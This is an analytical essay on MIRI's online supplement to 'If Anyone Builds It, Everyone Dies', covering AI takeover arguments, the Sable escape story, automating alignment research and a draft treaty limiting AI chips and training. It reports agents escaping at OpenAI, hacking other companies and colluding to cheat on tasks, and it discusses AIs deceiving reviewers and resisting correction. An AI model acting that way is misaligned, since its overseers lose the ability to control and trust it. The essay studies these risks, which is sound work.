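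MIRI makes three arguments in reply. First, AIs probably won't pick up preferences from whatever they read about. Doing so looks like a human quirk, perhaps due to peer pressure and our tribal past. Second, if an AI did pick up a wish for free people to get what they want, it would be one preference among millions. The others would distort it, so the AI would want to make some changes to the people it kept. Third, "free people getting what they want" has many possible meanings, and few of them are good. MIRI gives seven examples. An AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world, or hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might decide that all animals count about equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

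The best objection to all this is that an AI could spare us and lose very little energy. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ of them reach Earth, which is less than a billionth. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors could leave a gap for our daylight and still capture nearly all of that power. A faint preference for leaving people alone would be enough for it to do so, even if it didn't share our values or love us, and an AI trained on an enormous quantity of human writing seems fairly likely to have one.

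MIRI considers nearly the same case, an AI that spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on us. Its answer is convincing on whether we would have a good future. Most ways of caring slightly about people would not make them free and happy, and MIRI adds that it would be a tragedy for humanity to live in a terrarium when it could have filled the stars. In a related answer, *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, MIRI expects life as a valued relic to be horrible too.

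But the book's title says that everyone dies, and in five of MIRI's seven examples people go on living, if digital copies count. They live badly, under rules they hate or with minds that someone else has altered. The second and third parts of the reply are therefore weak against someone arguing about survival rather than happiness. MIRI could answer that an AI that preferred edited humans would replace the existing ones, so everyone alive today would still die. That would be true of some of the examples, but not of the one in which the AI governs us by the values of the 2020s.

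The argument that we wouldn't survive, then, depends almost entirely on the first part, that AIs won't pick up even a faint concern for us. MIRI says it would "mostly guess" this and gives a sentence of explanation. It adds in a footnote that such a concern probably wouldn't last once the AI began to reflect and change itself. That isn't obvious either, since an AI that cares about something has a reason to keep caring about it. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on much the same reasoning when they say that a capable AI would resist correction.

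There is also a tension with the supplement's discussion of consciousness, where MIRI allows that an AI trained to predict humans may copy some of the mechanisms behind our feelings. These mechanisms might be useful elsewhere and give the AI feelings of its own. If feelings could arise that way, perhaps a little kindness could too. MIRI thinks the AI would later replace such parts with more efficient ones. Efficiency is a good reason to replace a tool, but whether it is a reason to drop a preference depends on what else the AI wants.

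The objection is also incomplete, because the calculation about sunlight describes an AI that has already spread through the solar system. Before then, the AI has only Earth to work with, and to keep people alive it must leave them farmland, breathable air and a bearable temperature while it builds. People might also try to switch it off or build a rival. In the first few years, these drawbacks could easily outweigh a faint preference for keeping us alive, and we would be dead before sparing us became easy. This seems a better defence of "everyone dies" than the argument about badly granted wishes.

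### Consciousness

Some people accept that an AI might replace us and aren't sure that this would be so bad. Chapter 5 of the book includes the question of whether letting something smarter take our place would be a meaningful end to humanity. According to MIRI, however, the book doesn't discuss machine consciousness, so it leaves out whether our replacement would be conscious.

MIRI separates three things that people mean by "conscious": real understanding, knowledge of oneself, and subjective experience, which is what it's like to be something. It expects any superintelligence to have plenty of the first two. Its doubts are about the third, and its first argument comes from AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal reasoner that Hutter devised. With some of the notation left out, it chooses its next action like this:

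best action = argmax Σ … max Σ [r(k) + … + r(m)] × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum runs over every computer program q that fits what AIXI has seen so far and what it might see next. Each program is a guess about how the world works, and its weight halves with every extra bit in its length ℓ, so shorter guesses count for more. The part in square brackets adds up the rewards r from the present step k to a final step m. The alternating "max" and Σ signs mean AIXI picks the best action at each step and averages over what might happen next. In theory AIXI could solve an enormous range of problems, though no term in the formula stands for a feeling.

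AIXI is limited evidence about real machines because it would need infinite computing power. A mind with finite computing power might need consciousness as a shortcut, and MIRI acknowledges that something the AIXI formula leaves out could matter.

The other argument is that a behavior and the feeling that accompanies it can come from separate machinery. You could in principle wire up a body without a brain to go through all the motions of a sneeze, and nothing would feel the sneeze. MIRI thinks that thoughts are similar, and points out that evolution often solves one problem in several ways. Fireflies make light with their own chemicals, while anglerfish keep glowing bacteria. Mammals chew with teeth, while birds grind food in a gizzard with swallowed stones. Consciousness may be how humans reflect on their own thinking, but there may be other ways to do it.

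MIRI is less confident in its guess that a superintelligence would not be conscious than in its prediction of extinction, and it says it becomes less sure every year about current AIs. This caution seems right, because although the examples of sneezes and gizzards show that a function can have more than one mechanism, nobody knows whether experience is a mechanism that an engineer could leave out. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026), a self-described sceptical overview, goes through ten features that might be essential to consciousness.

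These points affect how bad the outcome would be but not the chance that we die, as MIRI acknowledges. A future in which curious, conscious AIs killed us and then built a magnificent civilisation would be less tragic than a dead universe, although MIRI thinks it quite unlikely. It suspects that some AI researchers have this future in mind when they seem unconcerned about human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares describe their values as cosmopolitan and hold that conscious AIs would deserve rights and good treatment. They would also like companies to make consciousness in AIs less likely for now, if anyone finds out how, so that we don't mistreat beings that matter.

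These pages are partly a caveat and partly moral philosophy. The book's argument about survival doesn't depend on them, but its argument for a ban is weaker without them, because a reader who expects AI successors to be happy and conscious could accept every prediction in the book and still not want a ban.

### New technologies and the story of Sable

An AI with no use for us would still need the ability to get rid of us. The printed chapter 6 argues that it could do so without impossible technology. MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 6* introduces online discussions of future technology, which mainly give technical support for that claim.

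The website's answers for chapter 5 argue that a superintelligence much better at arranging atoms could have tools far beyond ours without breaking any law of physics. Living things show that matter can do remarkable things, such as growing a cow from grass, and human chemists are only beginning to match some of what cells do. Evolution also rarely finds the best possible design. Engineers threw out most of the details of birds when they built aircraft, and the aircraft flew much faster.

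This argument about what is possible is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how soon an AI could do it. New technology usually takes experiments, which take time even for someone who thinks very fast. The printed chapter considers this question, so a reader doesn't need the website for it. MIRI's *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* offers some historical support. In 2021 experts were still saying that AI wouldn't master human language any time soon, and ChatGPT arrived the next year. The public learned about the atomic bomb on a single morning in August 1945. But the bomb had taken years of work by well over 100,000 people, so it shows how suddenly a technology can surprise outsiders rather than how quickly one can be built.

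Chapters 7 to 9 turn these possibilities into a story in which an AI called Sable escapes from its maker, Galvanic. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a note on a 40-minute video version, mentions some details of the printed story. Sable works on a large set of mathematical problems and thinks in raw numbers rather than words, and a pandemic later spreads in several waves. The video simplifies the plot and makes the AI's abilities closer to those of existing systems.

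The supplement answers eight questions about the story. Its most important addition is an explanation of why the story isn't a prediction. MIRI points out that each choice in the plot may be plausible even though the whole is very unlikely. If a plot contains ten choices and each has a 70% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. MIRI argues that the ending is much easier to predict than the route, because many routes lead to it.

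Only the earlier chapters can support that last claim, since one story can't show where all the others would end. A hole in the plot therefore doesn't refute the book, and a gripping plot isn't much evidence for it. Yudkowsky and Soares stand behind two parts of the story more firmly. They say the ending is their actual best guess about what is physically possible, and that they made the middle unusually slow so that people could follow it. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could then have jumped from the opening of chapter 7 straight to chapter 9. Yudkowsky and Soares chose the slower version because a faster one would have felt less plausible to readers, though they think real events could easily go that fast.

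## What does the website add on the companies' safety plans and the proposed ban?

The last part of the book argues that nobody can yet make a superintelligence safe, so governments should stop anyone from building one. Online, MIRI adds another argument against the companies' most important safety plan, which is to have AIs do the alignment research. MIRI calls this argument "secondary", but it is more important than that, though it needs some correction. The website also adds the text of a treaty, which shows in detail how a ban could work. MIRI's researchers have since replaced the international agency at the centre of the treaty with an arrangement between the United States and China.

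### "Truth-seeking" and "submissive" AI

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives two reasons why Elon Musk's "truth-seeking" AI wouldn't be safe: nobody knows how to give an AI exactly that desire, and a superintelligence that had it would kill us anyway. The book's website supports the first reason with details of the Grok episode. Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". Grok sometimes replied as if it were Musk, and xAI eventually ordered it not to look up what Musk, the company or Grok itself had said on controversial topics. Musk hoped to fix the problem by training new versions on data without the material he blamed for it. MIRI doubts that this will help, because training an AI to seek truth doesn't reliably make it care about truth.

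The claim that a truth-loving superintelligence would kill us is the symmetry argument again, because free and healthy people aren't an efficient way to produce truths. The argument works against an AI that wants as much truth as possible. But many people who ask for a truthful AI only want one that doesn't lie to them, and an AI could be honest without turning the Earth into laboratories. An honest AI could still harm us without lying, but its makers could at least ask what it was planning. MIRI's other reason still applies, because nobody knows how to train even this kind of honesty into an AI and be sure it will last.

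Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist when the book came out, wants AIs to be "submissive". In his design, an AI would search for actions that meet an objective while staying within built-in guardrails. MIRI complains that the main account of the idea is a presentation with few specifics. It also objects that companies can't make the AIs they grow care about guardrails, any more than they can make them want a wonderful future for everyone.

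That is a good objection to training a chatbot to be obedient. It is less fair to LeCun, who agrees that today's language models are hard to control and wants a different design for that reason. If his design differs enough from current techniques, the book's main claim doesn't cover it. But a guardrail against harming people works only if the AI can predict which actions would harm them, and gradient descent would presumably still have to grow the part that predicts this.

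MIRI has a better point about how companies behave, since the industry didn't wait for LeCun's design, whatever its merits. In 2023 LeCun said that companies wouldn't give agency to systems as hard to steer as language models, or connect them to the internet and let them act freely. By 2025 an AI called Truth Terminal was running in a loop and posting freely on Twitter, and many companies were promoting AI agents. In a post for the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky and Soares report that agents started breaking loose within OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July.

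MIRI uses the history of passwords to answer readers who suspect that the companies have better plans in private. A computer that makes 1,000 guesses a second needs about three days to find a typical short jumble of letters, digits and symbols, but about 550 years to find four random common words, which are also easier to remember. The person who wrote the American guidelines that called for jumbles apologised in 2017, but banks were still demanding them in 2025. MIRI suspects that this is because good passwords hardly affect profits, or because executives can't tell which expert to believe.

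AI companies have a commercial reason to fix behaviour that customers can see, since customers won't keep a product that insults them or leaks their email. They have much less commercial reason to work out what a far more capable system would do once nobody could correct it. The comparison with banks is therefore reasonable for the problem MIRI cares about.

### Having AIs solve alignment

OpenAI once had a team that aimed to automate alignment research. The team has since disbanded, and one of its leaders went to Anthropic. MIRI thinks the idea is now central to Anthropic's strategy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, also describes automating alignment research as a key focus at Anthropic. It adds that no AI company has published a detailed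 plan for doing so.

The book argues on pages 188 to 192 that an AI too weak to be dangerous probably can't solve alignment, and that people could trust a stronger one's work only if they had already aligned it. Scher and colleagues develop the same worry, saying that early human-level AIs would have to be either aligned, and so trying to help, or misaligned but controlled well enough to do useful work anyway. They think either case is unlikely and would be hard to confirm.

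The online argument is about the people who receive the AI's answer. It has four premises:

1. Solving alignment takes a much deeper understanding of intelligence than we have, and human scientists have made little progress on this in seventy years.
2. An AI that could reach this understanding would also be smart enough to plan and deceive.
3. Because the problem is so hard, researchers are very unlikely to be able to tell a correct solution from a wrong one, or an honest one from a trap.
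4. Spotting flaws doesn't remove them, because researchers can keep asking for new proposals until one is too complicated for them to see what is wrong with it.

The printed argument depends mainly on what the AI wants, but the online one applies even to an AI that sincerely wants to help, because it could make a mistake that its makers would have no way to catch. The claim that early AIs will be friendly enough to trust is therefore a reply only to the printed argument.

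### Is checking as hard as solving?

MIRI infers that a solution would be hard to recognise because it is hard to find, but this doesn't follow in general. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is correct. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that a computer can check in minutes once someone has written out every step in a formal language.

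These answers are easy to check because everybody agrees beforehand on what counts as correct, and a wrong answer does no harm. Alignment has neither advantage at present. Nobody has a definition of "aligned" that a proof checker could use, and a flawless proof about a bad definition would be useless. People also can't test what a superintelligence will do with real power by giving it that power, since they couldn't take it back if the result was bad.

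MIRI should therefore base its third premise on the lack of a theory and of a safe final test, not on the problem's difficulty alone. This argument is stronger, and it uses only what the book already says about alchemy and about engineers who can't learn from a fatal mistake. But its conclusion is less permanent, because a good theory would make checking easier, and AIs might help find one. Physics students learn to follow arguments they could never have invented, and MIRI doesn't consider whether an AI could teach alignment researchers the same way.

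Researchers can also check parts of a solution. They could train small models to have hidden bad aims and see whether a method that an AI has proposed can find those aims. The researchers would know the right answers because they put the aims there. This test could rule out a method, but a pass would show only that the method works on models too weak to outwit the researchers.

MIRI's fourth premise holds up well. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one plan in 100 is correct, and that reviewers accept every correct plan but also 5% of the wrong ones. From 100 plans they would accept one correct plan and about five wrong ones, so an accepted plan would have about a one in six chance of being right. If they accepted only one wrong plan in 1,000, about nine in ten accepted plans would be right. If the AI revised a wrong plan twenty times and each version had a 5% chance of being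 accepted, the chance that reviewers would accept at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A deceptive AI would be harder to deal with than these numbers suggest, because it would look for the mistakes its reviewers were most likely to miss.

MIRI also argues from experience that the field hasn't shown it can tell good plans from bad ones, even when humans propose them, nobody is trying to fool anyone and there are years to think. Its examples are plans such as Musk's and LeCun's, but plenty of people reject those. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to get useful work from AIs that may be misaligned. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he disagrees with much of the book but thinks its objections to the naive plans are fine. People can apparently recognise a bad plan, which only requires finding one flaw. It is harder to be sure that a plan is good, because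 it may have flaws that nobody has found.

MIRI's own proposals assume that people will be able to recognise a solution one day. Scher and colleagues would lift their ban once alignment researchers had built a record of success over years and agreed on which methods work. MIRI's claim may therefore be that people can't recognise a solution in a hurry, during a race, when its author may be trying to trick them. That is more defensible than claiming that people could never recognise one, which would contradict MIRI's proposals.

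The best reply is a plan that doesn't require people to check a complete solution. Shlegeris says that the book doesn't answer the most thoughtful plans for automating alignment research, though he admits that hardly anyone had published them. A commenter on his review describes one in which the US government and the leading companies secure several years, and the companies keep their AIs at about the level of the best human experts. The companies use those AIs to run many experiments to reduce the risk of scheming, gradually relax their controls, and hand the work over to the AIs. The AIs then align their successors, and so on. People would have to judge whether AIs about as able as themselves were trustworthy, but would never have to judge a theory of superintelligence.

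That is an easier job, and the online argument doesn't show that it is impossible. But it is still hard, and a mistake at the first handover could carry through to every later one. Supporters of this approach aren't very confident either. In the same discussion, one of them guesses there would be about a 50% chance of a misaligned takeover if AI development went ahead at its default speed with around 5% of the effort going to well-aimed alignment work. An opponent compares the plan to getting from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years.

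In 2026 the companies still hoped to delegate safety work to AIs, and nobody had shown that this would work. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed in a June interview that the leading companies have broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence. Irving thinks the plans could work but knows of no strong argument that they will, and he expects superintelligence in two to three years. AIs had become much more capable, and agents could already automate hours-long software tasks in 2025. But Yudkowsky and Soares report that swarms of agents at OpenAI coordinated to cheat on tasks in the summer of 2026. Having one AI check another's work is risky if AIs will cheat together.

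### The chip limit and the draft treaty

Chapter 13 of the book proposes a global ban. In addition to the limit of eight unmonitored chips, governments would prohibit research that would make AI more powerful or efficient. MIRI's *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* defends both proposals. It argues that the limit would affect few individuals because nine H100 chips would cost at least $270,000. It also weighs the delay to some interesting projects if the limit is too low against everyone dying if it is too high.

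This is a good reason to choose a low limit, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be eight chips, since the same reasoning would support four or one. Setting the number requires estimating how dangerous a given amount of computing is and how much people would lose without it. MIRI's draft treaty begins to do this by limiting training as well as chips. It measures computation in FLOP, which are single operations such as a multiplication.

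The table shows the treaty's limits and how long sixteen H100s would take to reach them if they ran at half their top speed, a combined 7.9 × 10¹⁵ or so FLOP per second. Sixteen is the most H100s that anyone could keep unmonitored under the treaty.

| Training | Rule in the draft treaty | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report needed | Up to 15 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance; an international agency can monitor, refuse or pause the run | 15 days to 4 years |
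| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban | Nearly 5 months or more |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | 4 years or more |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 38 times over the limit | About 150 years |

The chip limit makes it impractical to train a large model from scratch in secret. It is less effective against further training, because someone could download an existing model and exceed the limit on such training within half a year using unmonitored chips. The treaty prohibits this, but inspectors who check only large data centres wouldn't see it.

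MIRI's draft treaty would set up an International Superintelligence Agency to monitor clusters above the chip limit. States would have 120 days to move these clusters into facilities declared to the agency, and would have to give it a list of every chip, updated at least every 90 days. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors couldn't verify. The agency would also track new chips from the factory onwards. It could inspect a suspicious site at 24 hours' notice, up to twenty times a year in each country, if a majority of its fifteen-member Executive Council agreed.

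The research rules cover better training methods, more efficient chips, training across scattered computers and any approach to AI other than machine learning. The agency would decide which of this research to ban and which to supervise. States couldn't fund, publish or teach banned research, and the agency might interview former AI researchers and track where they live and work. The rules could also restrict alignment research. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AIs follow people's wishes, but it also made chatbots far more useful, so it would have counted as restricted under this wording.

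MIRI defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can test for that safely, anyone who exceeds the treaty's training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build one. States wouldn't have to prove what a developer intended to enforce the treaty, but a company that went slightly over the limit to build a better translation program would legally be pursuing superintelligence.

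That matters because any member state could act against such a project. It would normally have to try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, but in an emergency it could go straight to cyberattacks, chip seizures or military strikes. It would have to limit harm to civilians, explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat was over. It couldn't use the operation to take territory or change a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

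The treaty's Executive Council would have to vote before an inspection but would review a military strike only afterwards. MIRI presumably wants states to be able to act faster than a committee can. Still, a mistaken strike does far more damage than a mistaken inspection, and states outside the treaty wouldn't have promised not to retaliate. The threat of a strike is also much less believable against a country with nuclear weapons, such as the United States or China, where most of the leading AI companies are.

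A state could withdraw with twelve months' notice. During that year, it would have to help the agency ensure that it couldn't build dangerous AI afterwards, by giving up its larger chip clusters and chip-making equipment or letting the agency disable them. Other states could still attack it if it later tried to build such AI. These terms make sense if one superintelligence anywhere would kill everyone, but a great power would have to accept that joining is close to irreversible.

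### Later versions of the treaty

Work on the treaty began before the book came out. In May 2025, Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compared several possible futures, including a US attempt to control AI development alone and a standoff in which countries sabotage each other's projects. Barnett and Scher found an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all of them except Off Switch and Halt, in which the world builds the ability to stop dangerous AI work and then stops it. The website draft followed in September.

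Scher and colleagues published the next version in November 2025 and called it an agreement rather than a treaty. They kept the training limits and the sixteen-chip threshold but changed who would be in charge. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets out the new rules article by article.

| Subject | Website draft, September 2025 | Agreement, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, usually by majority | At first only the United States and China, unanimously |
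| Who verifies | Mainly the new agency | A smaller technical body, with the two countries' own intelligence services |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Goes ahead if the agency doesn't reply or ask for more time within 30 days | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Research on training methods | Restricts any improvement in the capabilities or efficiency of the most advanced models | Restricts large steps towards superintelligence or large savings in computation |
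| Leaving | Twelve months' notice | Twelve months' notice |

The new arrangement seems more realistic about what the United States and China would accept. Under the website draft, countries with no advanced AI could outvote either of them on its own data centres, and neither would be likely to accept that. But if both must agree to every decision, each can apparently block a finding against itself. The agreement then depends on what each side's spies can discover and on each side's fear that the other will withdraw, which is roughly how the two superpowers kept to arms control agreements in the Cold War.

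Scher and colleagues also explain more fully why a limit on chips isn't enough. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, work that needs sixteen chips today would need about five next year, two the year after and less than one the year after that. To keep up, governments would have to monitor ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues think this may be impossible and would certainly be wrong. Their case for the research ban is much stronger than the few sentences in the website's answer on chips.

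The problem may be worse than they thought. A month later, a post on the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *MIRI TGT Blog* suggested that the computation needed to match what other AIs can already do may be falling by a factor of 60 a year. At that rate, a capability that needs sixteen chips now would need only one in about eight months. A research ban might slow this trend, but if the estimate is right, the limits would need frequent cuts for as long as research continued.

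The agreement also depends on governments acting early. Scher and colleagues designed it mainly to control training. They warn that if someone has already trained an AI that can cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI development, governments will also have to control how people use it, which would take more invasive measures. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached the hacking ability of a nation state by March 2026, which is at least close to the danger Scher and colleagues warn about. A version for late 2026 would probably need stricter rules on running existing models, and the 2025 text has few of them.

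MIRI has also changed its position on smaller steps. In a note to the website draft, it advised governments against measures that only preserve the option of halting later, because the situation was already "clearly out-of-hand". In MIRI's later summary, the United States and China might first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and start tracking chips domestically. They would then warn each other of large training runs and test ways of verifying limits before signing the full agreement. MIRI still wants a complete halt, but this plan includes steps governments could take before they are ready for one.

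They don't seem ready yet, though the political situation has changed. MIRI reports that in 2026 the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees called for a possible slowdown, and one of its memos collects Chinese statements in favour of international cooperation. The agreement appeared in the proceedings of an academic conference in July 2026. In June, however, the treaty's definitions on the website still referred to the International Superintelligence Agency, so someone who followed the code in the book then would have found the older scheme.

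### Shlegeris on the quality of the proposals

A more detailed treaty helps a critic who wonders how a ban would work, but it doesn't address Shlegeris's objection. He had heard that the website gives more detail on the book's proposals, but his concern was that "they aren't very good interventions to push for". He prefers "relatively incremental interventions".

Shlegeris says little in his review about what is wrong with the chip limit itself. His main objection comes from his disagreement with the book's thesis. He expects the years before superintelligence to bring many chances to reduce the risk, some of them from AIs stronger than today's that help with safety research. The treaty's limit would prevent companies from training these AIs. It would rule out even a new DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about four times the permitted computation. The agency could allow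 larger runs for work such as safety evaluations, but only if two thirds of the Executive Council agreed.

Several commenters defended the ban. One thought that chapter 11 is enough to justify a moratorium, even for readers who reject the book's earlier arguments, because a field as immature as alchemy shouldn't attempt something that has to work the first time. Another said that Shlegeris surely wouldn't choose to have safety research try to keep up with a racing industry. Shlegeris agreed that the world is making a huge mistake by not being far more cautious, and said that if most people shared his beliefs, they would handle the risk very differently. But he wasn't sure that "pause now" would describe what they did.

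The two sides are therefore closer on what to do first than the review suggests. Tracking chips, sharing information about large training runs and developing ways to verify limits are incremental steps that come early in MIRI's later plan. The two sides disagree once governments have to decide whether companies may train more capable AIs. A ban would deprive people of their best research assistants if they could check those AIs' work on alignment. Otherwise, the AIs would be much less useful for this research, and waiting would be safer. The treaty can't settle this, but the argument about checking solutions could, and MIRI gives it only a few paragraphs on a page about other people's plans.

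## Should more of the argument have been printed?

Darren McKee, who wrote *Uncontrollable*, an earlier introduction to AI risk, argued in his review that the book should have been at least 20% longer. He expects most readers never to open the website. Those who replied included a MIRI staff member and someone who had worked on the website. Everyone was guessing how readers behave, and nobody seems to have published figures that would settle the question. But working through the guesses gives more support for a slightly longer book than McKee's opponents thought there was.

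### McKee's review and the replies

McKee thought chapters kept ending just as they were getting started. On pages 203 and 204, for example, Yudkowsky and Soares write that it might help if more people understood how spooked the experts are and how fast AI is moving. McKee wanted pages of examples and quotations there but found a short overview. He also wanted more answers to common objections, and an account of how governments, companies and billionaires would react to a limit of eight chips. Many of the people he hopes to reach read only a couple of nonfiction books a year and are unlikely to read two about AI risk, so the one they choose may need to contain the whole argument.

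The codes at the ends of the chapters didn't reassure him. He believed most people would not use them and that audiobook listeners were even less likely to. The audiobook lasts a little over six hours, compared with more than ten for *Uncontrollable*. Making it 20% longer would have added about an hour and a quarter.

McKee admits he has an interest in the matter, because he thinks his own book is the better introduction. Someone involved in drafting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suspected that some reviewers would have criticised the opposite choice just as readily, and wished reviewers had stated their standards before publication. That complaint doesn't apply to McKee, who had in effect stated his by writing a longer book himself.

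The person who had worked on the website thought that making the book another 20% longer would cross an important threshold, because people who aren't particularly invested will only choose a short book. This person divided readers into those who want the basic argument and those who want to understand it well enough to contribute, and doubted that 20% more would help much. They also expected that most buyers wouldn't finish the book, and that a lot of people would read at least some of the free pages.

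The MIRI staff member had met many humanities researchers who refuse to read anything over 300 pages. The staff member agreed with some of McKee's other criticisms and wasn't defending any particular length, but objected to his treating such decisions as obvious when MIRI's team and about a hundred other people had spent months reading and drafting. Another commenter thought the length was great for newcomers, and said that readers will think of counterarguments, but that answering them even briefly would soon make the book much more than 20% longer.

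Soares had explained the policy four months before publication. MIRI had tested the text on people who knew nothing about the subject, and he said that arguments developed with informed sceptics would go online instead. This separation makes less sense because a newcomer can become a sceptic within a page. Someone who has just learned that superintelligence might kill everyone may wonder why nobody would switch it off. This reader wants more than the basic thrust but has no plans to contribute to the field, so the division into two kinds of reader leaves them out.

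### What 12,000 more words would hold

McKee's 20% comes to about 12,000 words. At the book's present density, that would add 47 pages and take the American hardback from 259 numbered pages to 306. After the comment about researchers who stop at 300, McKee said that 15% would do. That would add about 35 pages, for a total of 294, which is under 300, the only page limit anyone in the discussion named. The publisher could also have fitted more words on each page. McKee describes the margins and spacing as large, and at 300 words a page instead of 255, a text of 72,000 words would fill 240 pages, only five more than the present text.

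The online answers on keeping an AI in a box, switching it off, warning shots and whether experts understand AIs total about 6,800 to 8,500 words, judging by MIRI's listed reading times. All four would fit, with at least 3,500 words left for another topic, such as whether an AI would care about us even slightly. The commenter who feared that the book would keep growing is right that it couldn't answer everything, but Yudkowsky and Soares had already chosen some objections to answer in print and could have chosen a few more.

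They could also have made room without lengthening the book. McKee suggested shortening the story of Sable and using the space to explain how the proposed policies would work. The MIRI staff member didn't like the story either. One of its defenders replied that nearly every newcomer asks how exactly an AI would take over, that the story answers this question, and that most readers would much rather have a clear story than a set of extrapolations. A shorter story could still answer the question, though it might be less gripping.

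When a review in Transformer, a publication about AI, drew similar complaints about missing material, a defender of the book replied that it is hard to address everything in 233 pages and recommended the online resources. No book can address everything, but Yudkowsky, Soares and their publisher chose the length of this one.

### Working through one commenter's numbers

One commenter on McKee's review estimated that a book 20% longer would have roughly 20% fewer readers, and that the extra length would convince roughly another 5% of readers. The commenter concluded that making the book longer would be a mistake.

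Suppose 1,000 people would read the short book and it would convince a share p of them. The longer book would have 800 readers and convince a share p + 0.05. It therefore convinces more people in total when:

0.8(p + 0.05) > p
0.04 > 0.2p
p < 0.2

If the short book convinces 10% of its readers, it convinces 100 people and the longer one convinces 120. If the short book convinces 30%, it convinces 300 people and the longer one convinces 280. The commenter might instead have meant 5% of the original readership, or 50 people. In that case, the longer book convinces more people if the short book convinces less than 25% of its readers (0.8p + 0.05 > p, where p is the share the short book convinces).

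So the commenter's conclusion follows only if the short book convinces more than a fifth, or perhaps a quarter, of its readers, and the commenter doesn't estimate that share. Losing a reader reduces the number of people convinced only if the short book would have convinced that person, so a loss of 20% can matter less than a gain of 5%.

McKee strongly disagreed with the 20% loss and thought the extra length would hardly change the readership. The table shows how much the result depends on the size of this loss, with the gain fixed at 5%. In general, if the longer book loses a share d of the readers and convinces an extra share g of those who remain, it convinces more people in total when p < g(1 − d)/d.

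| Readers lost to the extra length | Longer book wins if the short one convinces fewer than | The same, with the 5% counted on the original readership |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 100% |
| 10% | 45% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 12% | 17% |

If the longer book lost only 2% of the audience, which is closer to what McKee seems to expect, it would convince more people than the short one, however convincing the short one was. But the result depends just as much on how many more readers the added text convinces. If another 12,000 words convinced only an additional 1% of the remaining readers and still drove away a fifth of the audience, the longer book would convince more people only if the short one convinced fewer than 4% of its readers.

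The calculation also assumes that the people who give up are as easy to convince as those who stay, which may not be true. Let q be the share of the lost readers whom the short book would have convinced. The longer book then loses 0.2q of the original readership and gains 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so it convinces more people whenever q is below 20%, even if the short book is very convincing to everyone else. People whom 47 more pages would put off are probably not very interested, which might make them hard to convince. But they might also be easy to convince, because they have never heard the argument and haven't taken a side. MIRI especially wanted to reach these people, so it would most need to know q.

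MIRI wants more than a large number of converts. One commenter complained that "laymen" describes how much people know, not who they are. MIRI reports that several members of Congress said the book had a valuable influence on their thinking. One legislator who understands how a ban would work may matter more to MIRI than many readers who are only worried. This is a reason to print more about the treaty, though MIRI can also brief legislators in person.

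On these numbers, a book of just under 300 pages looks like the better choice. It would have answered several of the objections newcomers are most likely to raise, and nobody in the discussion had shown that this length would put many people off. The case for the full 20% is weaker, and the case for trying to answer everything sceptics ask in print is weaker still.

### Who opens the website?

McKee's prediction that most readers won't use the codes can be true even if more people read some of the website than finish the book. The prediction covers only the book's readers, but the free pages can also attract people who never bought it and followed a link from an argument on a forum. In an invented example, 100,000 people buy the book, 30,000 finish it and 10,000 of the buyers open the website. Links bring in another 50,000 visitors. The website has then had 60,000 visitors, twice the number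 who finished the book, even though nine in ten buyers never opened the website.

Both predictions would then be right, but the visitors from elsewhere wouldn't help McKee's reader, who puts the book down at the end of a chapter with an objection unanswered. The format probably matters too. Someone reading the e-book can tap a link, but someone with a paper copy has to pick up a phone, and someone listening in a car can't safely do either.

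According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), the book was available by June 2026 in Spanish, Italian, Bulgarian, Dutch, Korean, Portuguese and Japanese, with German and Mandarin editions expected later that year. McKee's case is strongest for any translation that lacks a translated supplement, because readers who can't read English have only the printed argument.

Others thought the argument should not have been a book at all. In a LessWrong discussion called *can someone please explain to me why "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" is not a free eBook/blog post?*, one commenter said an online compendium would have done better because "nobody actually reads books". The commenter compared the book with AI 2027, a free online scenario that they thought had attracted more attention than almost anything on the *New York Times* bestseller list. Someone at MIRI agreed elsewhere that AI 2027 had made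 more visible impact so far, but was more hopeful about the book's future influence.

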